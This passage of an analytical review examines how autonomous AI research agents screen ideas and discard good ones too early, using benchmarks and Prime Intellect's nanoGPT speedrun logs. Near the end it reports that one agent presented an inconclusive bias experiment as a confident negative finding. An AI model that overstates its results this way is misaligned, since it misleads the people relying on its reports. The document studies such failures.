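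The researchers then tried forking at fixed times, either once at half of the budget or twice, at one third and two thirds. Both schedules beat a single run on all six tasks they tested, and two forks did better than one on four of them. Some of these averages rest on only one or two runs, so they can't establish which schedule is best. The tests also didn't vary how long each branch runs before the agent judges it, and that length matters most for a slow starter.

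*ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a blunter limit on a whole project. Its agent tests ideas in rounds and evolves new ones from the results. If no idea has succeeded after a set number of rounds, the agent stops the project. This limits the compute a hopeless project can use, but it also ends a project that would have had its first success one round later.

### Strategies that gain late

A stall trigger did work in another setting. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, with 100 experiments per run and three runs per task. All six used the same language model and code editor, so differences in their results should come from how they chose their next experiment.

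The two best agents used very different strategies. The AI Scientist v2, which runs a four-stage tree search, improved on the starting code by 0.193 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of the task's metric. Autoresearch, a simple hill-climber that follows the standard keep-or-discard loop, improved by 0.192. Results on some tasks varied widely between runs, so the two are effectively tied.

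They arrived at this tie at different times.

| Agent | Average final improvement | First improvement at step | Share of improvement from the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 16 | 30% |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 9 | 19% |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 11 | 12% |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 15 | 22% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 13 | 11% |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 16 | 32% |

If a lab gave each strategy a trial of ten experiments, it would often see an improvement from Autoresearch and none yet from the tree search. It would then drop the tree search, which ends up level with the best. But a slow start doesn't indicate a good strategy either. AIRA, another tree search, started just as slowly and made just as much of its improvement late, but finished joint last. Across all 324 runs, an earlier first improvement went with a better final result, but the magnitude of the correlation was only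 0.29.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the hill-climber does well when many small changes help and gets stuck when few do. To test this, they built AdaptiveSearch, which climbs greedily until it has gone a set number of steps without improvement. It then opens several branches from the best candidates it found earlier and works on them in turn. Its average improvement was 0.208, higher than any of the six agents'. The researchers tested it on the same 18 tasks they had drawn the idea from, so new tasks would give a stronger test.

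Unlike the hill-climber, AdaptiveSearch can return to a version that is no longer the leader. That protects a strong runner-up, but the branches start only from the top candidates, so a good idea whose one experiment went badly won't get another.

### When the arms are different ideas

The loss of an arm matters more when each arm is a distinct idea. The agent in *Idea Search* (2026) keeps a bank of ideas and uses a modified UCB rule to choose which one to implement next. It picks the idea with the highest value of

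1/rᵢ + (α/N) √(ln(1 + T)/(1 + tᵢ)).

Here rᵢ is the idea's rank by current score, tᵢ is the number of times the agent has implemented it, T is the total number of implementations, and N is the number of ideas. The default α is 1. Ideas without a score start at the maximum, so each one should get at least one implementation.

The first term is 1 for the top-ranked idea and 1/2 for the second. With 16 ideas, the exploration bonus of an idea that the agent has implemented once can't make up that difference until T exceeds 10⁵⁵. In practice, the selection step therefore works like the greedy rule, and the leader gets every further implementation unless its own score drops below another idea's.

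If the best of the sixteen ideas is better than the others by 0.5σ, it ranks first after one run each only about 14% of the time. Setting α to about 7 would give the second-ranked idea another try within 64 runs. A rule can therefore include an exploration bonus and still give nearly every idea too few runs, because the size of the bonus depends on constants that few users will check.

In each round, *ScientistTwo* adds a fixed number of untested ideas from its original list, starting with the most novel, to the ideas it has evolved from earlier results. This ensures that some ideas get tested that would otherwise wait behind refinements of the early leaders. But the reserved places are only for untested ideas, so they don't help an idea that failed its first test through bad luck or a bug.

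### A budget-dependent rule and a hurdle after one result

PrimeScientist, the system that Yu and colleagues built, stores research plans in a tree. A language model proposes new plans as variations of earlier ones, and a coding agent carries out the plans that the system selects. In the system's random choice between plans, the weight of a plan v that grew from plan u is

Q(v)^α if the system has tested v, and
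(Q(u) √P(v))^α if it has not.

Q is the average score of a plan and its surviving descendants, and P(v) is the language model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how well the plan will do. The exponent α is 1/r, up to a maximum of 10, where r is the fraction of the budget remaining.

This formula puts untested plans at a disadvantage, whereas UCB gives untested arms priority. Suppose two plans grew from the same parent, and one has been tested and scored as well as the parent, while the other is untested and has an estimate of 0.5. At the start, the untested plan has 71% of the other's weight. Halfway through the budget it has 50%, and with a tenth of the budget left it has 3%. The agent may therefore never test an original plan that the language model underestimates. In one search, on why separately trained networks learn the same images early, PrimeScientist pursued plans about label noise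 and network architecture but never ran its planned comparison of optimizers and batch sizes.

A tested plan is then eliminated if it scores more than 0.05 below its parent's branch average. Suppose that a single result has a standard deviation of 0.1 and that a new plan is exactly as good as its parent, which also has one result. Chance alone would eliminate the new plan about 36% of the time. On one benchmark, PrimeScientist runs each plan twice and records the higher score, but this lowers the figure only to about 33% because the parent's score is also the higher of two.

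The branch average that later plans must compete with can also rise over time, because PrimeScientist leaves out the scores of eliminated plans. If a branch has a true value of 0.6 and the system keeps only results above 0.55, the remaining results will average about 0.65.

Yu and colleagues tested their selection formula by replacing it with other rules. On eight tasks with one search each, the formula averaged 0.598, compared with 0.563 for greedy selection, 0.551 for a tree version of UCB and 0.546 for random selection. A second comparison used a smaller language model, six tasks and two or three searches per rule.

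| Exponent α | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rises as the budget runs down | 0.537 |
| Fixed at 10 (nearly greedy) | 0.507 |
| Fixed at 0 (random) | 0.502 |
| Fixed at 3 | 0.452 |

The rising exponent did best in both comparisons, which is some evidence for exploring early and concentrating later. But the middle value of 3 did worse than both extremes. If the results depended mainly on the balance between exploring and exploiting, a middle value would more likely fall between the extremes or beat them, so chance probably explains part of these differences.

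Every version used the same 0.05 hurdle, so the experiments don't test whether that hurdle removes good plans or whether a second run before elimination would be worth the extra compute.

### Scores that change with the test

All of these rules depend on the scores they receive. Earlier work found that agents in machine-learning competitions got worse when they searched for longer. Researchers attributed this to overfitting, in which the agents tuned their programs too closely to the validation data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the real cause was inconsistent evaluation.

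In the older set-up, each agent chose its own validation data and reported its own score, so a mediocre program could lead the ranking because it had an easy split of the data. AIRA2 divides the data once. Agents train on 80%, a separate program scores them on a hidden 10%, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final submission.

The researchers compared the two set-ups on 30 competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and converted the results into positions on the human leaderboards. With consistent evaluation, the average submission beat 71.8% of the human entries after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72 hours. With self-reported scores, it beat 56.8% after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72 hours. The gains from consistent evaluation are 15.0 and 19.7 percentage points, though the paper's text gives them as 13.0 and 18.4.

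A comparison of ways to choose the final program is further evidence that the agents did not overfit to the hidden 10% of the data that guided the search. If they had, choosing by the score on that 10% should have given worse results as the search went on. Instead, performance on the real test data kept improving, and choosing by the untouched 10% made little difference.

The comparison between the two set-ups is less specific about the cause, because it removes the fixed split, the hidden labels, the outside scorer and the separate data for the final choice all at once. Possible causes of the damage include random variation between splits and errors in the agents' own scoring code. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe one bug that gave perfect validation scores whatever the data, which ended further progress in that search.

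A false high score causes false negatives because good programs with accurate scores rank below it. AIRA2 never deletes a program, but it chooses which ones to develop by rank. A program of rank r in a population of N gets a weight of (N − r + 1)⁵. With 20 programs, the first has a 26% chance of selection, the tenth about 1.3% and the last less than one in ten million. One misleading evaluation can therefore leave a good program with almost no chance of being developed.

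### Counting the good ideas that an agent threw away

Final scores can show that one allocation rule beats another, but neither they nor the number of successes can show a rule's false-negative rate, the share of good ideas it drops. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites the results of DeepScientist, a research agent that generated about 5,000 ideas, of which 21 (0.4%) led to genuine innovations. The selection process could have found every good idea or missed most of them and still produced that yield.

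The only direct way to find out is to re-test some of the ideas the agent dropped. The table shows what would happen if researchers re-tested 60 ideas chosen at random from the 4,979 that didn't succeed, assuming that a re-test always identifies a good idea.

| Good ideas missed | False-negative rate | Share of dropped ideas that were good | Chance that the re-test finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
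| 21 | 50% | 0.4% | 77% |
| 50 | 70% | 1.0% | 54% |
| 189 | 90% | 3.8% | 10% |

If 1% of the dropped ideas were good, the agent missed 70% of all the good ones, but the re-test would probably find none of them. Researchers would need to re-test about 290 ideas for a 95% chance of finding at least one good one, which few labs can afford. *Jr. AI Scientist* reports generating only about ten ideas for each paper to be improved on, and describes the search for one that works as very expensive.

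A better sample focuses on ideas that just missed the cut. In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, the agent kept 50 and dropped 10 of the 20 good ones. One run per idea would produce those numbers if good ideas scored about 1.74σ higher on average than weak ones. The 60 highest-scoring dropped ideas would then include about 3.5 good ones on average, compared with 0.6 in a random 60 of the dropped ideas, and the chance that they include none would be about 1%.

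Four new runs for each of these 60 ideas would take 240 runs, about a quarter of the compute used in the original screening. If the agent judges the ideas only on the new runs and sets the threshold halfway between the two true means, it recovers about three of the ten lost ideas and accepts about two weak ones.

This works for ideas that were slightly unlucky. An idea with a serious bug, or one that starts very slowly, may score far below the cut. The sample should therefore also include some ideas from the bottom of the list, and the re-test should start with a check of the code and run longer than the first test.

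To estimate the overall false-negative rate from such a sample, researchers have to correct for the unequal chances of selection. They might re-test every second idea among the 60 nearest the cut and one in twenty of the other 890, or about 75 in all. Each good idea found in the first group then counts as two, and each one found in the second counts as twenty. The second group makes the estimate uncertain, since finding one good idea there adds twenty to the estimated number of good ideas dropped, but without it the researchers would have no information about bugs and slow starters.

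Fork-and-flush would suit an audit of this kind. Its 178 later rounds discarded three branches each, or 534 in total. Researchers could pick 60 of those branches at random and give each the same further budget that the winning branch received before the next fork, about 9% of a full run. This would use as much compute as five or six full runs and show directly how often the branch that led after the short trial would not have gone furthest.

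## The nanoGPT speedrun experiment: ideas dropped after one training run

Agents' logs can show why they dropped an idea, even if nobody re-tests it. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which describes 153 runs where 18 models worked on the same research problem without human help.

The problem comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. In this branch, contestants improve the optimizer and related settings so that a model with 124 million parameters reaches a validation loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. The agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps, and the best human entry reportedly needs 2,600.

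Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. To claim a record, it had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859. Prime Intellect set the threshold slightly below 3.28 so that a recipe would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck.

### A wide spread of results

The table shows the best run of eight of the models, in training steps.

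| Model | Record after 24 hours | Final record | Length of the run in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 1.6 |

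Prime Intellect warns that these results vary a lot. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model with the same tools were about 54 steps apart. To save compute, the researchers started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising one. If the results of such runs follow a normal distribution, the best of three is about 40 steps better than a typical run at that point. The ten-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 therefore means very little. Fable 5's lead is much larger. Its run was also much longer, but it was already ahead after 24 hours.

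The researchers stopped all but each model's best run after a day, which is a form of early elimination. Grok 4.5 was 20 steps ahead of Opus 4.8 after 24 hours but finished 102 steps behind, although the two runs were about equally long. These were different models, but two runs of the same model could also change places, so the researchers may have stopped some runs that would have finished ahead.

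### The noise in one training run

We can estimate σ, the noise in a single training run, from the bar for a record. The bar is 0.00141 below the target, and a normal variable falls 3.09 standard deviations below its mean once in a thousand times. The average of eight runs has a standard deviation of σ/√8, so

σ = 0.00141 × √8 / 3.09 ≈ 0.0013.

This σ is calculated from the bar; Prime Intellect did not publish it. With it, the usual error formula shows how often an idea that truly lowers the loss by 0.001 looks worse than the current recipe.

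| Runs of each recipe | Chance that the better recipe looks worse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 8 | 6% |

The true noise may be lower, because Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate that was slightly too large and the bar may be based on it. If σ is 0.0010, the error rate with one run each is 24%.

The qualifying bar limits only false positives. A recipe whose true loss is 0.001 below the target would fail to qualify about four times in five. That is reasonable for a public record, but an agent that uses the same bar to decide which ideas to keep will discard most small improvements.

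An agent has time to test some ideas more than once, but not all of them. According to *the era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026), one optimizer run takes about 15 to 20 minutes. If the agent runs one experiment at a time, it can test 72 to 96 ideas a day with one run each, or 9 to 12 with eight runs each.

### One seed, one crash, one small gain

Prime Intellect reports that almost every model found the same winning ideas, and that the models differed mainly in how they ran and interpreted experiments. Weaker models would reject a whole family of ideas after testing one of them on a single seed. They also treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad, and discarded gains that were too small to meet the threshold on their own.

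Grok 4.5 dropped row normalization twice because of bugs in its own scaling code. Row normalization rescales the rows of a weight update so that none is much larger than the others. If the code gets the scale wrong, every update is too large or too small, which has much the same effect as a bad learning rate.

More seeds would not have helped. Suppose row normalization lowers the loss by 0.001, but a bug raises it by 0.004. The buggy version would look worse than the current recipe 95% of the time with one run of each, and more than 99% of the time with three.

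Small gains can add up, so an agent that discards each one can miss a larger improvement. Suppose an agent's recipe has a true loss of exactly 3.28, and the agent finds four changes that would each lower the loss by 0.0006. A recipe with one of these changes has about a 4% chance of clearing the bar, while a recipe with all four has a 98% chance. An agent that requires each change to set a record by itself will probably reject all four.

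### Two optimizers that failed in testing

In two logs, an agent rejected an optimizer. In the first, Kimi K3 tried Soap, one of the optimizers that Wen and colleagues found could overtake Muon late in training. The first Soap run ended with a loss of 4.788, while Muon-based recipes reached about 3.31.

Kimi K3 didn't drop Soap at once. It built a small test problem that takes almost no compute and found that Soap was very slow there too. After 50 steps, Soap's updates were almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the error fastest. This happened because Soap regularly switches to a new coordinate system, and the code carried over its record of past gradient sizes in a way that made the record wrong for the new coordinates. Kimi K3 changed the code to rebuild the record after each switch and trained the model again.

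The loss fell to 3.571, so the bug accounted for about 82% of the original gap to Muon. Kimi K3 still rejected Soap. The remaining gap of 0.26 is about 200 times σ, which is too large to be chance, though unsuitable settings or a second bug could explain it. The result justifies rejecting that version of Soap in that recipe, but it is weak evidence against other versions.

In the second log, DeepSeek V4 Pro considered PSGD, the family of optimizers that includes Kron, and simulated several update rules on random data before using any GPU time. The first simulation had a target that no rule could reach, because it required a rank-8 matrix to equal the 16×16 identity matrix. A later version rescaled its results, which erased the quantity it was supposed to measure. When another version crashed in a standard numerical routine, DeepSeek V4 Pro moved PSGD down its list of priorities, although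 it had not yet tested two of the planned rules.

Prime Intellect presents such simulations as examples of good research judgement, since they can save expensive training runs. But they can also lead to an idea being dropped without even one training run. PSGD was shelved mostly because of faults in the simulation, and no training run ever tested it.

### Earlier signs from two agents

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a smaller experiment from May, with two agents and about 10,000 training runs. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. Both had internet access and could read human entries to the contest.

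When they tried a new optimizer, they didn't always retune basic settings such as the learning rate first. Prime Intellect thinks this led them to drop some promising directions too early, and gives Soap and the related optimizer Shampoo as an example.

In the final session, both agents' best recipes used Soap for some of the model's layers. Soap probably improved those recipes, because the researchers had the agents remove components one at a time to see which ones still helped. This makes Soap one of the better documented candidates for a false negative by a research agent. The evidence isn't conclusive. The rest of the recipe had changed by then, so Soap might have been useless in the first session even with a good learning rate.

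Codex also stopped some training runs before the learning rate had fully decayed. A high learning rate keeps the loss up, and much of the improvement comes as the rate falls. A schedule that keeps the rate high for longer can therefore easily look worse in the middle of a run and better at the end, and such schedules were among the winning changes in August. An agent that stops runs early may reject changes like these, which is the slow-starter problem from hyperparameter tuning.

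An agent can also give up on a whole search. After about 43 hours of the first session, Claude Code tried three settings for the final phase of the learning-rate schedule, and all three failed. Over the next few hours it repeatedly said it had exhausted its options, then resumed work. Finally it sat idle for two and a half hours, until a person told it to continue.

After a restart, Claude Code found Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had published, and it became part of the best recipe from that session. The agent may have been right that it had used up the ideas on its own list, but it had not looked for new ones before the restart.

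### Testing again after a change

The stronger models in the August experiment were slower to reject an idea. They repeated borderline results on three seeds and did eight runs only when that seemed worthwhile given their estimate of the noise.

A simple version of this rule shows why it is efficient. Suppose an agent has an accurate estimate of its current recipe's average loss. It runs each new idea once and drops it if the loss is more than 0.001 above that average. Otherwise it runs the idea twice more and keeps it if the average of the three runs beats the current recipe. The agent wrongly drops about 13% of ideas that truly lower the loss by 0.001, compared with 22% if it decides after one run. Ideas that make no difference use 2.6 runs on average, but ideas that raise the loss by 0.003 use only 1.1, so the extra compute goes almost entirely to ideas that might be good.

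The stronger models also treated a negative result as applying only to the recipe they had tested, so they retried failed ideas when the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to tuning β₂, which controls how much weight an optimizer gives to the size of past gradients. One late re-test by Fable 5 saved 31 steps.

Such re-tests can succeed because changes to a recipe affect each other's value, unlike the arms of a standard bandit. For example, a form of averaging that used to do nothing may start to help if a new schedule keeps the learning rate high for longer.

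The same dependence can make a change that once helped useless. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had led to its previous record, because a new kind of normalization had made them redundant. In the May experiment, Claude Code saved about 20 steps in a thorough round of removing components and retuning the rest. An agent that never removes anything may reject a good new idea because it clashes with an old one that no longer helps.

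When Fable 5 could find no more gains from single changes, it tested pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but better together. Testing ideas one at a time cannot find such a pair, no matter how many seeds are used.

An agent with 20 rejected ideas can re-test each one once in five to seven hours, but testing each of the 190 possible pairs once takes two to two and a half days. Even if none of the pairs made any difference, about 42 would look at least 0.001 better than the current recipe by chance, and the agent would have to run those again. It therefore needs a reason to try a particular pair, such as a way one change could repair the damage done by the other.

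### Comparing two recipes on the same seed

The agents also found a way to reduce noise with less compute. In 62 of about 100 runs that Prime Intellect examined, the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting the estimate in the instructions, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 of them, the agent found that training the same recipe twice on the same seed gives slightly different losses, because GPU calculations aren't perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds.

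An agent can exploit this by training both the old and the new recipe on the same seed. A seed that is unlucky for one recipe will often be unlucky for the other, and the bad luck cancels when the agent subtracts one loss from the other. If both losses have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

With different seeds, ρ is zero and the variance is 2σ², as in the earlier calculations. The table again uses σ = 0.0013 and a true gain of 0.001, with one run of each recipe.

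| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that the better recipe looks worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0018 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.0013 | 22% |
| 0.75 | 0.0009 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.0006 | 4% |

If two recipes' results on the same seed have a correlation of 0.9, running each recipe once on a shared seed compares them more reliably than running each eight times on different seeds. Prime Intellect reports that several models rebuilt their screening around shared-seed comparisons, but doesn't give the correlation.

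The interpretation of one of Kimi K3's experiments depends heavily on ρ. Muon repeatedly applies a formula with three coefficients to each weight update, and Kimi K3 found coefficients that looked much better in a simulation. In training, the loss was 3.28895 with the new coefficients and 3.28684 with the standard ones, a difference of 0.0021. If the two runs used different seeds, coefficients as good as the standard ones would look at least this much worse about 12% of the time. If the runs shared a seed and ρ was 0.9, that would happen about once in 8,000 times.

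A shared seed can also mislead an agent. The correlation between two runs is likely to be high when their recipes differ in one small setting, and lower when they use different optimizers or initial weights. If a change alters how the program uses its random numbers, the two runs may share nothing but the seed number. Sharing a seed therefore helps least with the most novel ideas.

An agent may not notice this, because the easiest quantity to measure is the variation between repeats of one recipe on one seed. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.0003, the agent expects differences between equally good recipes to have a standard deviation of about 0.0004. But if the new recipe's losses have a correlation of only 0.5 with the old one's, the true standard deviation of the differences is 0.0013. A good idea whose loss happens to be 0.001 higher would then appear 2.4 standard deviations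 worse, and the agent would probably reject it with confidence.

Some recipes also work better on some seeds than on others, so repeating a comparison on one seed may give a precise answer that is wrong for most others. The agent should therefore run both recipes on each of several seeds and compare the results seed by seed. With three such pairs of runs, and a correlation of 0.75 between the two runs in a pair, the error rate is about 3%, compared with 17% for three runs of each recipe on unrelated seeds.

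Finally, the record attempts always used the same eight seeds. An agent that also screens its ideas on those seeds may gradually adapt its recipe to them, which would make its records look better than they are. New ideas would then have to beat an inflated score, as in the loops that Hu and Tang studied.

### What the comparison between models can show

The experiment doesn't show that careful testing caused the good results associated with it, because nobody assigned some agents to re-test ideas and others to trust a single seed. Models that re-test more may also write fewer bugs, choose better experiments and understand optimizers better, and any of these could explain their records. Prime Intellect credits a combination of research taste and good modelling of noise.

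The researchers also don't report how many good ideas each model dropped. They describe weaker and stronger models by summarizing what they saw in the logs and giving a few examples. The experiment covers one task, with short runs, a precise score and many small improvements that can be combined. Re-testing might be less worthwhile where each run takes a week.

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of re-testing from the effect of general ability. Researchers could run one model many times and require half of the runs, chosen at random, to use three seeds and check the code before rejecting any idea. If two ordinary runs differ by about 54 steps after 24 hours, detecting a 30-step benefit with 80% power would take about 40 runs in each group. This would use about 15,000 GPU-hours on the same machines, close to the roughly 14,000 that the May experiment used.

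Most models found the same winning ideas, so researchers could list the changes in the best recipes and use the existing logs to count how often other runs tested and rejected each one. They could then re-run some of those rejected versions, with the code repaired and the learning rate retuned, to see how many were false negatives. This would take fewer runs than auditing random discards because it covers only ideas that have already worked somewhere, but it would miss any good idea that every agent rejected.

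That gap matters because none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect can't tell whether the cause is a real limit of the models or the set-up of the speedrun. Early rejection could be part of the explanation, since a new optimizer starts with untested settings and code and is compared with a heavily tuned recipe. In one part of the May experiment, the agents could work only on ideas that passed a novelty check, and none of these improved the baseline. The ideas may have been bad, but the agents often failed to retune the learning rate, so they couldn't reliably tell.

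### Too few samples in other research tasks

Agents also draw conclusions from too little data when they study questions that don't involve training a model. *FIRE-Bench*, the benchmark on rediscovering published findings, has an error category called laziness for agents that run an experiment on too few samples to reliably detect a pattern. The paper doesn't report how common this error is, but most failures came from poor experimental plans and faulty conclusions. The agents were mainly versions from August 2025, so newer ones may do better.

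Sometimes the task limits the agent to a small sample. In one task, the agent had to test whether language models improve their answers when asked to check them, with only 300 calls allowed to each model. It used 30 questions from each of three sets. GPT-3.5's score on the maths questions fell from 83% to 80% after two rounds of checking, a difference of one question.

In another task, an agent investigated whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for patients of some races. It wrote 500 prompts about 100 patients but could extract usable answers from only 182 responses. It found no significant differences and concluded that the model showed no such bias, although the published study had found one. *FIRE-Bench* attributes failures on this task mainly to the lack of a proper control condition. Losing almost two thirds of the data would also have made a real difference harder to detect,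 yet the agent reported a negative finding instead of an inconclusive one.

The results also varied when the same agent repeated a task. On one question, Claude Code averaged 66.7 out of 100 over three attempts with a standard deviation of 47.1, consistent with two perfect scores and a zero. So when an agent writes its own experiment, its verdict on an idea depends on how well it carried out that attempt as well as on the seeds. For an idea with no close substitute, a second agent that writes the code from scratch could catch a bug that the first one would repeat, as Grok 4.5 did with row normalization.
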